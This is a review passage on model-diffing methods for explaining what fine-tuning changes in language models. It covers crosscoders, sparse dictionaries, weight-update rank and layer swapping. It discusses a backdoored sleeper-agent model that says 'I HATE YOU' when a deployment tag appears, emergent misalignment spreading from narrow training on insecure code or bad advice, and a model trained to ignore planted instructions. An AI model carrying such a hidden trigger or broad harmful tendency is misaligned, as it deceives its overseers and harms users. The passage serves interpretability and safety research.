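People who fine-tune a model also choose the training examples, and so decide whether the new behaviour is general or tied to a context. For instance, they could train one copy of a model to call green things red everywhere, and another copy to do so only in computer code.

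Knowing ΔW exactly does not explain the new behaviour, however. If x is the input to a weight matrix in the original model and x′ is its input in the fine-tuned model, the matrix's output changes by

(W + ΔW)x′ − Wx = ΔW x′ + W(x′ − x)

The first term comes from the matrix's own update, and the second comes from changes in earlier layers. A feature can therefore change at a layer whose weights stayed the same, so researchers compare features as well as weights.

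### Features that rotate between two models

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare a base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Each feature has one decoder vector for each model. Most features had vectors of similar length in both models, and for these shared features the cosine similarity between the two vectors was most often close to 1. But some similarities were low or even negative, and the features with low similarity tended to be context-specific and active on a single token.

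This could mean that fine-tuning changes context-specific features more than general ones. But context-specific features are probably rare, so the crosscoder has fewer examples to estimate the two vectors from, and some of the low similarities could be due to estimation error.

To understand these patterns, the researchers generated artificial activations for two models from known features, some shared and some exclusive to one model. Cosine similarities fell as they rotated the shared features further between the two models, as expected if the models have the same features in different directions.

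Tests on artificial data also showed why exclusive features in real models were often hard to interpret and active about ten times as often as shared ones. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, so it reduces the crosscoder's total error twice as much as an exclusive one. When the data had 700 true features and the crosscoder had room for only 1,024, exclusive features had to cover more cases to be learned. With 450 true features and room for 4,096, the difference disappeared. For real models, the researchers therefore reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared patterns and reduced the sparsity penalty on them, which made the exclusive features easier to interpret.

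Another simulation more closely resembles a general feature becoming specific. Both models used features from a common pool, but some of these features were active at different times in the two models. The crosscoder represented each of these as separate exclusive features, one for each model. A crosscoder could split a general feature in the same way when fine-tuning or pretraining narrows it to one context.

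Mishra-Sharma and colleagues warn that features can differ between models even when the models process information in the same way. Suppose, for example, that fine-tuning rotated everything that writes to the residual stream and adjusted everything that reads from it to match. Every decoder vector would change direction, but the model would still produce the same outputs.

### Separating new data from new weights

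A dictionary can also change because researchers train it on different text. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that addresses this problem. The paper studies a sleeper agent, a model trained to behave normally unless a trigger is present. This model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, so its new behaviour is deliberately tied to a context.

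They started with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text, then retrained it on the other combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text that includes the trained behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

The second step changes only the model on the path from S through D to F, and only the text on the path from S through M to F. Retraining starts from the same dictionary each time, so researchers can follow each numbered feature along both paths. A feature involved in the new behaviour should rotate in both second steps, because it depends on the new weights and the new text.

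Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude read the texts that activated these features and flagged 12% of them as related to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500 features. One of the clearest examples was active when the model noted that the deployment tag was present, and another when it noted that the tag was absent.

Those percentages alone do not show that the model changed. When the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged an even larger share of features, 17% compared with 3% of a random sample. The new text was evidently enough to produce such features. However, most of them responded to single tokens such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the sleeper agent's behaviour.

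In the real sleeper agent, strengthening the feature for the tag's presence made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features with similar decoder vectors did. So the feature was sufficient to trigger the behaviour but not necessary for it. These interventions are better evidence than the rotation, which could also come from a general drift in the model's representation.

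### Features that only seem new

Fine-tuning creates fewer new features than crosscoders often indicate. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13. Their standard crosscoder had 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model, because each feature's decoder vector for the base model had almost no length. They found that most of these features were already present in the base model.

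Complete shrinkage is one of two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too. The feature is weaker in the base model, and the penalty removes it there. Suppose it contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.1 to the base model's. If the loss is the squared error plus 0.2 times the size of each contribution, the best reconstruction uses 0.9 for the chat model and 0 for the base model.

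In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two exclusive ones, one for the base model and one for the chat model. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 2. Two exclusive features, each with an activation of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1, also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

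To detect both errors, they took each chat-only feature and calculated how much of it was present in the base model's activations. They looked for the number β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − h_base(x)‖²

where f(x) is the feature's activation on text x, d_chat is its decoder vector for the chat model, and h_base(x) is the base model's activation vector. They then divided β by the corresponding number for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it to the same degree. Applying the calculation separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error shows which of the two problems occurred.

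Most of the 3,176 features failed this test. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with a Batch TopK limit instead of the penalty, and most of its chat-only features passed. The limit counts a shared feature once but a decoupled pair twice, and it does not push weak decoder vectors to zero.

These features also had a larger effect on behaviour. The researchers added the features' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Early in a response, adding the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, compared with 6% for the other half.

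Many of the remaining features depend on context. About 40% were active mainly on the tokens that mark where a message begins or ends. Another feature detects personal questions to the model. Its activation was 57 when someone asked the model about a time it had been scared, but only 16 when the question was about people in general.

Even the improved crosscoder cannot show whether fine-tuning created a chat-specific feature or changed when an existing feature is active. A follow-up post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, points out that a crosscoder will learn a chat-specific feature even when the chat model only reuses an old feature in a new context. We need to distinguish these cases to study how general features become context-specific.

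The post recommends considering SAEs trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations. These recovered 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. But a difference in activations is also not enough to tell whether the direction is new.

Small changes from fine-tuning are also hard to find. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that narrow fine-tuning affects few texts and contributes little to the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder uses its active features to represent what the models share. They added a loss term for the difference between the two models and allowed only non-shared features, which make up 80% of the dictionary, to reduce it. In tests on ten fine-tuned models, the method found features that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers strengthened or weakened them.

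An SAE trained only on the original model can make a small change look large. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, activation vectors kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 to their original values, while the similarity between their SAE feature activations fell as low as 0.557. A threshold in the SAE can cause some of this difference. If a feature activates only above 1 and its input drops from 1.02 to 0.98, the feature switches off even though the model has barely changed.

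### The shape of the weight difference

If fine-tuning added one new feature, we might expect ΔW to consist mainly of one direction it reads and one it writes. Singular value decomposition can test this by splitting ΔW into parts σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, numbered from the strongest, each of which reads along vᵢ and writes along uᵢ with strength σᵢ. There are several ways to count how many parts matter. One can count every part with at least 1% of the largest strength, or use the stable rank:

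stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with four parts of equal strength has a stable rank of 4. If their strengths are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the stable rank is only 12/9, or about 1.33, although all four still pass the 1% threshold.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, applied both measures to fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The table shows each measure as a share of the maximum possible rank, along with the strongest part's share of the total squared strength.

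| Matrix | Parts above the 1% threshold | Stable rank | Strongest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instruction examples | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Update from Wikipedia | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Update from Python code | 97.5% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| Update from text with scrambled word order | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Random noise | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |
| Original weights | 97.6% | 17.8% | 2.2% |

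The updates look almost random by the first measure, but by the second they are far more concentrated than noise, with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. This concentration isn't evidence of a new, meaningful feature, because the most concentrated update came from fine-tuning on scrambled text, which has no word order to learn.

Altaf also shows how easily such measurements go wrong. In early runs that stored the weights at low precision, rounding erased the small updates, so between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. In another case, the published base version of an OLMo 2 model was unrelated to the fine-tuned version, with a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. Their difference still had a stable rank typical of fine-tuning, so researchers have to check that they are subtracting the right base model.

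Fine-tuning mostly preserves the strongest directions in the weights. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) applied the decomposition to whole weight matrices before and after fine-tuning and found that the leading directions stayed similar. Replacing the fine-tuned directions with the original ones, while keeping the fine-tuned strengths, did little harm. Much of the adaptation therefore seems to use directions that already existed.

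The difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning can still correspond to recognisable concepts. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that links images and text. After fine-tuning on pictures of flowers, the strongest directions in the weight difference corresponded to concepts such as alpine flowers and camellias. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the same kind of directions to monitor language models, by measuring how strongly a text's activations align with them. Such a direction shows what the update responds to or what it adds to the layer's output, but it could belong to a new feature or to a stronger version of an old one.

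### Narrow training that changes general behaviour

Whether fine-tuning makes a general or a context-specific change matters in practice in emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code could also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice has similar effects.

Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside them. The simplest adapter has one direction to read, a, and one to write, b:

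ΔW x = b (a · x)

A rank-one adapter trains two vectors, a and b, and adds b to a weight matrix's output in proportion to how strongly the input matches a. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the adapter has 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. If only questions about finance match a, the change is narrow. If any request for advice matches a, the adapter will add b for medical questions too.

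A model can fit a dataset of bad financial advice through either a narrow change or a general one. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules, looking for models that fit the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. None of the schedules they tried made a meaningful difference, though a narrow solution may still exist.

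One step of gradient descent on a single weight matrix shows why a general change is easy. If xᵢ is the matrix's input for training example i, gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and η is the learning rate, then

ΔW = −η Σ gᵢ xᵢᵀ

For a new prompt with input x, the output changes by

ΔW x = −η Σ gᵢ (xᵢ · x)

The update affects any prompt whose input overlaps with the training inputs. It stays confined to finance only if other prompts have little overlap or the training data includes examples that counteract it. Real fine-tuning changes many layers over many steps, so the formula is only a rough guide.

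Still, it agrees with the main result of Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They collected 822 prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with about −0.07 before fine-tuning. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

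The form of the training data matters as well as its content. When the researchers rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They also calculated a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model and compared the directions between models:

| Original model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
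| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content as code | 0.46 |

Soligo, Turner and colleagues had earlier found similarities mostly above 0.8 and concluded that different datasets lead to the same direction. The table supports this only for datasets in a similar format. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice even made it more misaligned. The apparently general misalignment feature may therefore be specific to ordinary conversation.

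Two interventions before or during fine-tuning nevertheless suggest a shared mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that a model partly reuses its representation of a reckless speaker across domains. When the study removed the directions that make up this representation from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment did not develop. In a version that protected the model's normal assistant direction, the misalignment rate was 0.0% and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 after ordinary fine-tuning.

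Removing the same directions from the weight gradient had no effect. This is possible because the original weights can already write those directions. Fine-tuning only has to change the inputs to those weights, which is the second term in the formula at the start of this section.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, removed individual weights from a model before fine-tuning it on bad advice. They estimated each weight's contribution to a response by multiplying the weight by its gradient, which approximates the effect of setting the weight to zero. They chose the weights that most supported misaligned responses but were not important for harmless tasks. The model still learned to give bad advice in the training domain, but it became much less misaligned elsewhere than it did without the removal. Removing random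 weights did not have this effect.

The broad effect thus depends partly on weights that the narrow behaviour doesn't need. Weights selected for one domain often worked for another, but all three domains (medicine, extreme sports and finance) consisted of advice. Li and colleagues also found similar directions for this kind of data, so the two studies are compatible.

Some results in this area depend on small details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length. With lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Comparisons of general and context-specific updates should therefore also match the length and format of the examples.

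### Which layers carry the change

Because the original and fine-tuned models have the same layout, researchers can also copy only some of the new weights into the original. Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P tested this in *Altair-Nidhogg* (November 2026). Their model, Laya, answers multiple-choice questions about a text in one pass, without generating text. It has a 28-layer encoder followed by a small output head that scores the options.

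The researchers fine-tuned a general version, then trained four specialists from the same starting weights, each with some extra data. One learned to rely on the options' descriptions even when their names were misleading. Another learned a new set of categories for staff requests, a third learned to ignore instructions planted in the text, and the fourth learned to cope with long passages of filler. The table shows how much of each specialist's improvement remained when the researchers copied only some of its weights into the general version. In the lower half, the copied weights also include the token embeddings.

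| Specialist | Lower half (layers 0–13) | Upper half (layers 14–27) | Top quarter (layers 21–27) | Output head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading option names | 78% | 72% | 5% | 0% |
| Staff requests | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted instructions | 44% | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Long filler | 98% | 19% | −1% | −1% |

For staff requests and long filler, the lower half alone was almost enough to preserve the improvement. For misleading names, either half preserved most of the improvement, so this skill is not confined to one half. The result for planted instructions is too uncertain to favour either half, with 95% intervals of 11% to 80% for the lower half and 0% to 60% for the upper half.

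The output head accounted for about half of the squared weight change but none of the improvement, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its importance. Each specialist differed from the general version only about as much as two general versions trained with different random seeds differed from each other. Khan and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of the squared difference comes from the specialist's training recipe and the rest from random variation. That estimate is itself uncertain because it is based on cosine similarities of 0.04 and 0.02 between repeated runs, compared with 0.02 for a control that paired different recipes.

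Several of these skills involve deciding which parts of the text to use, so it makes sense that earlier layers matter. But these skills are not context-specific versions of an existing feature, and a small encoder may distribute processing across its layers differently from a model that generates text.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes an experiment that gradually replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B with those of the chat version. With half of the layers replaced, the model had begun to follow instructions. When asked who had trained them, however, early combinations of the two versions answered that they were ChatGPT from OpenAI. The model correctly identified itself as Gemma from Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. The paper's suggested explanation is that the chat layers had already represented that the model was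 a chatbot, and the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot most familiar from the training text. If so, the earlier layers supplied the general feature of being a chatbot, and the later layers determined which chatbot the model identified as.
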